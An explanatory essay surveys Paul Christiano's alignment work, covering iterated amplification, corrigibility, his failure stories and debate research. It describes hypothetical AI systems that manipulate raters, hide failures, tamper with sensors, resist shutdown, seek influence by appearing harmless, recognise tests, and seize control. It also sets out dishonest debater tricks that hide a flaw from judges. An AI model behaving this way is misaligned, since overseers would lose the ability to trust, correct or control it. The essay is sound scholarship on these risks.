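# Paul Christiano's alignment essays, 2018 to 2021: from iterated amplification to low-stakes alignment

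## What problem was Christiano trying to solve, and how was amplification meant to solve it?

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and joined OpenAI to work on safety. From 2018 to 2021 he published a series of essays on his own blog and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. They start from iterated amplification, a proposed method for training AI on tasks too hard for people to perform or judge.

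Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with training. Developers choose a model, in practice a large network of adjustable numbers, and a training objective, which scores the model's behaviour. A program then gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the score. In supervised learning, the score measures how closely the model's output matches a known right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward for the result. A good training score is only weak evidence of how a model will behave on new inputs, because many different networks can do equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere.

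An objective may reward the wrong thing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction, which might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Finding an objective that rewards what people want is called outer alignment. Getting a model to pursue the objective reliably, including on unfamiliar inputs, is called inner alignment. Christiano compares the inner alignment problem to evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness, though they mostly want other things.

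He presented the proposal in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of 23 posts that began to appear on the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018. Many of the posts were older essays; Ajeya Cotra wrote one and Andreas Stuhlmüller another. Its five parts cover, in order, the problem, the intuitions behind the scheme, the scheme itself, the open problems, and some possible approaches to them. Christiano thought the intuitions might matter more than the scheme.

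### Intent alignment and its price

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this intent alignment, for instance in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned by Christiano's definition, because they were trying to get what H wants. More knowledge would make them a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

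The definition met resistance. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had helped to bring the word "alignment" into use, had used it to mean the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. Christiano granted that a broader definition was defensible, but he preferred his own because the broader ones included subproblems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. In discussion, a reader raised the more difficult case of an AI that runs a fixed, hand-coded procedure for inferring what the user wants, then optimises for the result. If the procedure is faulty, it is hard to say whether the AI is trying to help and failing or trying to do something else. Christiano had no precise way to tell these apart. He called the definition "extremely imprecise", since nobody knew how to apply a word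 like "trying" to a neural network, and he thought "what H wants" was even more problematic.

Christiano looked for a solution that would work for prosaic AI, meaning very capable AI built with roughly today's machine learning and without new insight into the nature of intelligence. In 2018 it was an open question whether such AI was possible. If it was, it might come soon, and researchers could already study its ingredients.

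The solution also had to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as an unaligned system built by the same methods. Otherwise, people who used it would lose ground to those who did not. Christiano stated this requirement in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which announced a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. As systems grew more complex, he wanted the extra cost of alignment to shrink towards zero as a proportion of the total. He would be pessimistic about a constant overhead, even one equal to the cost of the unaligned AI, and would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than that cost. He limited what he had to match, chiefly to model-free reinforcement learning (which learns by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings) and the planning method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

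"An unaligned benchmark" describes such a rival, a system that learns to predict the consequences of its actions, learns from human judgements which futures deserve a high score, and searches for the actions with the best predicted score. This system could be very capable, but it would steer towards futures that look good to the judges, including ones in which it has deceived them or tampered with what they see. Its learned parts might also misbehave on inputs unlike the training data. Christiano wanted an equally capable system without these faults.

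### How the scheme works

An AI with a fixed long-term goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction gets in the way of the goal. Christiano therefore proposed approval-directed agents, which choose each action by predicting how highly an overseer would rate it. As he explains in *Corrigibility* (2017), if the overseer presses the off button, such an agent turns off simply because the overseer prefers that. It matters a great deal whose rating counts, and when, as Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, drawing on an older argument by Abram Demski. An AI that wants a high rating tomorrow may brainwash the person who gives it, whereas an AI that puts its plans to the person as they are today will find that this person objects to brainwashing.

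The problem is that people cannot rate plans they do not understand. Christiano's idealised solution is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person with a hard question can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same with further copies, and so on without end. The person at the top only has to divide the question and assemble the answers. Such an endless tree of people could not exist, but it is the limit that a practical method should approach, and Christiano hoped that it would be extremely capable and still aligned with human interests.

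Amplification takes one level of the tree and replaces the copies with AI. A person, H, receives a question too hard to answer alone, breaks it into parts, gives the parts to copies of the current AI assistant, X, and composes an answer from the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the method with the defence of a computer network. H might ask about attacks on the servers, then about attacks on the routers, then about how the two could interact. Far enough down the tree, the questions are simple enough for a person to answer at a glance, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

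H and the copies of X are slow together, but they do better than X alone. In distillation, developers train X to give the group's answer in a single step, which makes it fast. H can then take on harder questions with the improved X, and the process repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical essay, summarises the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. At the start X answers at random, so H effectively works alone and X learns only what a person can answer unaided. After that, each round has to improve only slightly on the last. Christiano and colleagues thought this was a modest requirement, because human organisations often outperform individuals despite their internal politics, and copies of X have no politics, need not work efficiently, and can work one after another.

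In amplification, the standard for a good answer comes only from how H divides questions and weighs replies. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, also alternated between slow search and fast imitation of that search, but the rules of Go determined who had won. When H compares two designs for a transit system, H has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh one group's convenience against another's, and X should learn those value judgements along with the skill.

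For example, suppose H must find where item 1 ends up after eight applications of a permutation, a rule that shuffles a fixed set of items. This permutation sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. H asks one copy of X where four applications take item 1 and gets the answer 4. H then asks another copy where four applications take item 4 and gets 2. H gives 2 as the answer to the full question, and X trains on that question and answer. X could handle the four-step questions because, in earlier rounds, H had split them into two-step questions, and had split those into single applications, which H can look up.

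Each training example splits a question only once, and X's answers to the subquestions take the place of any further splitting. The finished model need not split questions at all. It may have found a shortcut, and Christiano and his co-authors counted on that because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop on permutations and four other tasks of the kind found in a computer science course. A hand-written program played H in place of a person, and a second network learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could call the program as little as possible.

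| Task | Question for the model | Calls to the program that played H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many applications of a permutation of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
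| Union find | What is the root of the tree that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |

The researchers started with problems of size 8 and raised the size, up to 64, whenever the model matched at least 85 per cent of its training targets. For comparison, they trained models by supervised learning on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning and about twice the computation per question. The aim was to nearly match supervised learning, since the amplified learner never saw the correct answers to the questions it was learning. The two methods differed more strikingly in how much instruction they needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of worked examples, while amplification used the 6,000 to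 24,000 calls per task shown in the table, which in real use would take hours of human time.

Errors in X's replies carried over to the amplified system. It was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several replies to all be correct. The loss of accuracy stayed small on these tasks.

The researchers did not test the central assumption, because they knew in advance how to divide every question. They wrote that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. They had also chosen problems with known answers so that they could check the results, and they had a suitable range of training questions from the start. In realistic use, the designer would have to find a range broad enough to cover every subquestion H might ask.

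### Yudkowsky's challenge

The sharpest early criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who published a long challenge in May 2018 that included Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky doubted that a system built from safe parts would itself be safe. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling slips of paper, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese. A bureaucracy of decent people who each see a few slips for a single day might likewise carry out a computation that none of them understands, and their decency would have no influence on it. He imagined workers who arrive knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asked how they could invent an advanced calculus-based method for training neural networks except by mechanically running a program smarter than themselves.

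Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but he thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He proposed starting with weak agents free of those pressures, combining them in ways that introduce none, and repeating the process. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

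Yudkowsky's other objection was to distillation. If an AI writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes, you can check that the program solves them, but it is harder to check that it does nothing else, such as sending covert radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have that person's properties and no others. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like a particular master that scholars couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. An AI able to imitate people exactly would therefore already be dangerously powerful, and a rougher imitation would not be guaranteed to have only the original's properties.

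Christiano replied that he also thought perfect imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. He was counting on the amplified overseer, which should be smarter than the model in training, to inspect that model's reasoning and recognise harmful side effects, and on separate techniques to prevent rare catastrophic errors. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. By his account, amplification was one part of a solution, and the other parts did not yet exist. He accepted most of the difficulties as genuine but denied that they were a reason to prefer MIRI's more theoretical research, which he expected to face the same difficulties.

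### Corrigibility and the broad basin

Corrigibility made Christiano hopeful about many rounds of training. He uses the word broadly, for an AI that keeps people informed, helps them find and fix its mistakes, and leaves them in effective control. Ordinarily, an agent with slightly wrong values would build successors with the same wrong values, or worse. But a corrigible agent that imperfectly understands what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would like it to understand better, so small errors should shrink over time. In *Corrigibility* he describes "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes" and compares successive AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on the balance beam others had imagined. Values might drift during amplification, but the system would keep trying to correct the drift unless it was large enough to destroy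 corrigibility.

Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, and that corrigibility learned in training gives no protection if the learning fails on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) raised a problem with learning corrigibility this way. Christiano wanted human overseers to see only small pieces of a task, partly so that no single message could manipulate them. Dai compared this with translation. Translators can't reach much of what they know by introspection and draw on it only when they see a whole sentence, so they can't use it on fragments. A person's sense of what is helpful, or of what leaves someone else in control, may be the same sort of knowledge. Small pieces would then produce an overseer who takes everything literally and misses ambiguities without noticing, while large pieces would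 bring back the danger of manipulation. Christiano awarded Dai $5,000, half the contest money.

In reply he separated corrigibility from competence. If a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks a bank without realising that the user would object, that is incompetence to Christiano. The AI is incorrigible if it hides the hack because it knows that the user would otherwise correct it. Such concealment is a deliberate act, and he thought training could more plausibly exclude it than exclude every misunderstanding. He called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" and said that he had no simple definition of corrigibility. In response to *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), he also conceded that nobody had pinned the concept down or had a training regime that they believed would ensure it. This matters because the basin argument is about agents that are already corrigible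 and does not show how to make one.

Researchers have since given the concept of corrigibility some of the precision it lacked. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits an agent's goal into five parts in a strict order of priority, including deference to people, preservation of the off switch, and the task reward. It proves that such an agent is corrigible in a formal model of the off-switch problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) shows how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance, using predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could block changes to its goal without penalty. Christiano had given about even odds that there was a clean concept researchers could state in advance. He had never expected to write it down in a form useful for building AI, and meant his systems to learn it.

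The later posts in the sequence propose ways to address some of the remaining gaps. Reliability amplification combines several copies of a model that sometimes fails into a system that fails less often. Security amplification is meant to make the inputs that cause misbehaviour harder to find. Christiano's suggested method for this, meta-execution, divides work so finely that no reader sees enough to be corrupted. But Eric Langlois won $3,000 in Christiano's contest for arguing that many harmless steps can together run any program, including an attacker's.

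### Prosaic alignment in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since made prosaic AI the usual kind of AI, and people still disagree about how well its alignment is going. Byrnes rejects iterated amplification outright because he thinks no system trained that way would become powerful enough to matter much to the problem of superintelligence. He wants to keep the idea of an approval-directed agent. He observes that people who take pride in their honesty do not usually trick their heroes into thinking they are honest, so something like approval-direction can exist in a capable mind, but he says he has no plan for building it into an AI.

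*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* is more hopeful. Its author's estimate of the danger has fallen over five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The author still guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on course to finish in time. Some critics deny even that much progress, and argue that prosaic alignment research has not addressed the hard problems. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, considers the threats separately in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks it increasingly unlikely that training a model to predict text will by itself produce a coherent misaligned agent. He had earlier put the chance of catastrophe at 20 to 25 per cent for a different route, in which developers reward AI systems for results on long real-world tasks and so select for systems that gather resources and power.

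## How did he expect a failure of alignment to unfold?

In *What failure looks like*, a short essay posted on 17 March 2019, Christiano told two stories of failure, one of slow decline and one of sudden breakdown. He assumed that people had not solved intent alignment, and that progress was gradual enough for AI to be in use throughout the economy before it became capable enough to escape human control. He thought failure would probably differ from the stock picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. If progress were much faster, he wrote, he would expect something closer to the stock picture, with the same problems playing out inside a single AI laboratory.

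### Getting what you measure

Christiano's first argument is based on the idea that some goals are easier to measure than others, which makes them easier to pursue by trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method fails for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live well.

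Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano argued that machine learning would strengthen this tendency, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. A police force that relied on it in this way would reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, but eventually it would do so by hiding its own failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating the public. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers persuaded them that their money was changing the world.

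For a while people would spot such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems grew more complex, designing the repairs would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and that job would also go to machines trained by trial and error on something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that people were losing control.

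In the comments, Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make such old problems worse, since a general intelligence should also be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals. Christiano replied that machine learning largely means trying things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI need not work this way, but thought that moving beyond this approach would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

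Carl Shulman, who studies long-term risks from AI, complained instead that the wording misled readers into believing that no AI would ever take power by force, and he pointed to this misreading in a Vox article. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state. He expected an AI takeover perhaps a year after the events of the first story, but had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to change the outcome. He did not expect killing to be an early sign of trouble, because he thought developers could probably train systems to avoid anything that would look unacceptable on video. The videos would therefore still look fine after people had lost control.

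Shulman raised Christiano's own warnings about AI that tampers with the cameras. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering pass through suspicious intermediate steps, which a weaker AI could catch for quite a long time. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he found near misses the most realistic failures. Shulman doubted that a near miss could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything.

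The essay also did not make clear why the decline should be permanent. Sam Clarke, in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), pointed out that no AI directly wipes out humanity in the first story, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only if people can never recover. Clarke described five mechanisms. Three explain a long delay: anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, those who profit from the systems capture the regulators, and it stays unclear whether life is getting worse. The other two could make the loss permanent, because society comes to depend on the systems and the systems themselves oppose attempts at repair. Clarke compared this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with the others, and trade at first made the Māori better off, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Christiano afterwards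 said he considered power-seeking by misaligned AI the main way the problem would get locked in, which makes the first story depend heavily on the second.

Later writers have argued for a gradual loss of control without that dependence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive AI takeover with smaller, connected disruptions that accumulate and gradually cross critical thresholds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI can fill those roles, ordinary people lose much of their leverage. Losses in one area then speed up losses in another, since economic power shapes politics and culture. This supports Christiano's picture of a slow and possibly irreversible decline, but it weakens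 his diagnosis that the trouble comes from AI pursuing the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the decline. Their case is theoretical and does not establish that the process has begun.

### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second argument is that training could select for policies that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of turning inputs into behaviour, and keeps those that score well. If the search finds a policy that understands the world and wants influence for its own purposes, that policy will also score well, because good performance is how an AI comes to be used and trusted. Its score therefore doesn't distinguish it from a policy that simply does what the developers wanted. Christiano worried more about influence-seeking that arises through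 chance variation and selection than about an AI seeking influence as a means to its assigned goal.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, and only a narrow range of goals match the intended one. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by scheming. Even then, while it understood the goal imperfectly, seeking influence slightly more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

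Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to remove once established. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, then seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. Tests can make this worse, because an influence-seeker will do whatever the test rewards. Inspectors can suppress the behavior only while they have some knowledge or understanding that the systems lack. If the systems are more sophisticated than people, the inspectors would have to be AI too, and they would face the same pressures.

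At first these systems would gain influence by being useful. Now and then one would fail openly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to defend itself against shutdown. If people handled these small failures well, there might never be a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, the systems would have less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off the first failures, which would put other systems in conditions unlike their training and cause them to fail too. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

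Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the last step. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that the world might not recover if all its leaders launched coups at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that it would not take strong coordination, and gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Ngo remained unsure that things would go wrong in this way. Another reader, who went back to the essay for examples, found it too vague to tell whether the AI systems would need to control armies or infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate. That criticism is fair, because Christiano explains in some detail why influence-seeking systems might arise but says much less about how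 they would win.

Dai worried more broadly that one vivid story would make people forget other dangers, such as AI-powered persuasion that leaves nobody able to think clearly. Christiano said he was describing only what would happen if intent alignment failed, and that AI would bring many other risks.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more fundamental objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent to do something but cannot see everything the agent knows or does. The agent can exploit this gap to obtain "agency rents", gains beyond what the principal would otherwise have to pay. Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that people with more capable agents lose more to them but also get more out of them. He suggested, for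 example, that a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously harmed by hiring cleverer advisers. He took Christiano to be predicting rents so large that better agents would leave people far worse off, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents in them are typically modest.

When two researchers raised this with Christiano in 2020, he said that his scenario did not require unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would enrich AI systems as a group, and people might well grow richer too. But people would hold a smaller share of influence over the future, and could end up worse off in absolute terms if they later came into conflict with AI. Theories of agency rents cover how much an agent can extract, not what it does with its gains. The researchers also found only two papers that modelled a principal who reasons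 less well than the agent. Economics is therefore less reassuring than Hanson supposed, though it doesn't show that the conflict will happen. The researchers still thought Hanson's reading of the original essay was reasonable, since Christiano had not made clear that people might stay better off in absolute terms.

Keeping influence-seekers out also depends on tests that predict how a system will behave in use. Alice Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026) that Christiano, in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, said AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. This would make an influence-seeking system harder to detect, but it does not show that any present system seeks influence.

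### Could people with aligned AI keep up?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019), Christiano considered the possibility that some AI systems would be aligned and others would not. The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

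Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1 per cent each. If every group can use its resources as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each can expect the same share of long-run influence, and people together can expect to keep 99 per cent. The argument assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources can use a comparable one to gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can use later, once they have worked out what they want.

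Christiano considered the assumption a useful starting point and looked for ways it could fail. The most important was a failure of alignment, since people cannot copy a strategy that only an unaligned AI can carry out. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them when they had no equally effective threat in return. And they care about the present as well as the distant future, which could give an unaligned AI a one-time advantage in competing for long-run influence. In the discussion he added that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

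Dai thought the problem was more fundamental. An AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and it may lose to one that pursues a long-term goal without such restraint. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow, short-term preferences when arguing that an AI would be safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the relevant preference was more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He said the AI should act on what the user would want on reflection, including the wish to stay in control, and admitted that his terms were confusing. His answer removes the apparent contradiction, but the AI must now also judge correctly what people would want after thinking about it.

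In a 2021 essay, Christiano described alignment as part of a larger aim of keeping competition for power from determining what people come to value. If aligned AI could earn money for people and protect them, they could take their time deciding what they want. He still expected manipulation between people to be a problem.

### A story with more detail

Christiano told the first story in more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he posted after Andrew Critch published similar scenarios in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He deliberately made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and he treated inner alignment as a surprisingly small problem.

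In Christiano's scenario, AI designs factories, manages investments and directs drones. Before long people cannot tell whether a factory design is any good, so they judge it by the results. In some early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine. People fix these problems easily enough. They penalise advisers when a fraud comes to light, judge factories by their corrected accounts and check the city by satellite. The AI learns to avoid whatever people will eventually recognise as bad.

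This works for years. People add more sensors and audit the auditors, and they grow healthier and richer. But other AI systems now build and run the safeguards, and their only real goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. Watchdogs still give warnings, but people can no longer tell which are true. Eventually the machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

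The weakness is that the method of repair works only on failures that people eventually discover. Christiano did not think this story was the most likely one. He expected society to be less competent and less united than in the story, and he thought some people at MIRI would find it very implausible that the AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people for so long. He also left out AI-assisted alignment research. In the story, it takes about three years to go from a slightly strange world to explosive technological change, and he thought it might really take anywhere from three to thirty.

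Researchers disagreed widely about which kind of failure to expect. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the answers of 75 people working on AI safety and governance, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each of five scenarios. Two came from the two parts of Christiano's essay, and the others were a takeover by a single superintelligence, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimates for the five lay between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The results show that specialists took both of Christiano's scenarios seriously, but they give little indication of which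 is more likely.

### How fast would it happen?

The stories depend on AI having time to spread through society before people lose control. Christiano had earlier described a gradual course as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. In late 2021 he debated this with Yudkowsky. Christiano argued that before anyone built AI able to transform the world, others would have built slightly worse versions that were already valuable, and that heavy investment would smooth out the jumps. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. He argued that fairly small changes had separated human brains from those of other apes, with enormous consequences, and he did not trust markets to anticipate such a change.

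In the discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Christiano said that he worked with a broad spread of possible worlds, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to rely on strong regularities that should hold in all of them. This made it hard to find a prediction on which they clearly differed. They did differ on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent.

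In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it counts modestly in his favour. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold the year before. Progress was faster than Christiano expected but not obviously discontinuous.

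By autumn 2026 Christiano thought very fast progress might be close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, with no precise model behind them. He gave higher figures that November in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and a risk of AI takeover over that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He thought the risk would be well above 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that significantly slowed them.

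His main reason was that AI may soon do AI research by itself. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and he thought six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. That is much closer to the fast case he had set aside in 2019, and it leaves little time for the slow decline of the first story. The second story fits better, though he now explains the danger more directly. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done in pursuit of goals correlated with reward. He said recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. Gibbs reports that Christiano, in his Toronto lectures, called for developers to slow down at once and to stop training larger models until they had a reliable way to slow down later.

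## Why did he come to doubt that amplification was enough?

In amplification, a person working with several copies of an AI supervises the training of a slightly better one. This is safe only if the person and the copies together know whatever the new model knows. If they don't, the model could recommend a plan because of a consequence that only it can foresee. Christiano tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) and several companion posts.

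Christiano called a question-answering system universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. A computation such as a chess program does not state its beliefs, so an observer has to infer them. If the program avoids a line of play, for example, an observer could reasonably say it believes the line loses. There are many ways to infer beliefs, and Christiano required the universal system to be better informed than the computation under any reasonable one.

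He defined "better informed" by whose estimate you would trust. Suppose you learn that the system puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and the computation puts it at 40. If you consider the system better informed, you settle on 70, because you expect it to have already taken account of whatever led the computation to 40. The formal definition requires you to defer to the system in this way on every quantity, whatever else you learn about the two sets of beliefs. He could not define the term as being closer to the truth on every question, because even true evidence sometimes moves an estimate the wrong way.

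A universal overseer would be hard to fool. If a computation designed a computer with a hidden backdoor, and we had reason to expect the backdoor to work, the overseer would know about it too. Christiano was cautiously optimistic about overseeing an AI that reasons its way to a new method, because the overseer could follow the reasoning. He worried more about programs that a search selects because they predict well. The only reason to trust such a program's rules of thumb may be that they have worked so far, with no supporting argument that a person could check. An overseer who ignores these rules will know less than the program does, but a good record doesn't prove that the program is safe, since it might predict accurately to win trust that it later exploits.

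### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Christiano hoped that amplification could at least verify any claim supported by a step-by-step argument, however long. Work on debate, a related method he had helped to devise in 2018, weakened that hope. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers before a human judge and divide the dispute into smaller and smaller parts until they reach a point the judge can settle. The judge sees only a tiny part of the whole argument, which should be enough if an honest debater can always steer the debate to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

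Beth Barnes and Christiano, then colleagues at OpenAI, tested debate by having people debate physics problems. In *Debate update* (2020) they reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two undisclosed primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick some value X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

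Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through that trick, but they also gave a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. The debater can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong. The judge would find nothing wrong in an honest argument either, so the two are hard to tell apart.

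Earlier theorems had suggested that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With limited debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or sound despite a few. Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and nobody can reliably tell this from a good split without expanding the whole tree of questions. Christiano later said that the tree could still be far larger than the overseer could read, but that the models' capability seemed to limit its size.

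In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and human judgement decides the last round. If one subclaim in ten is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the prover will gain nothing on average by betting either way.

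Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average winnings low with comparable computing effort, provided that each step has only a few subclaims. To show that an honest prover wins, they need two further assumptions. The AI must be able to answer every subquestion in its own argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most do would survive serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies. A mathematical proof may not be stable, because one wrong step can ruin it. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct.

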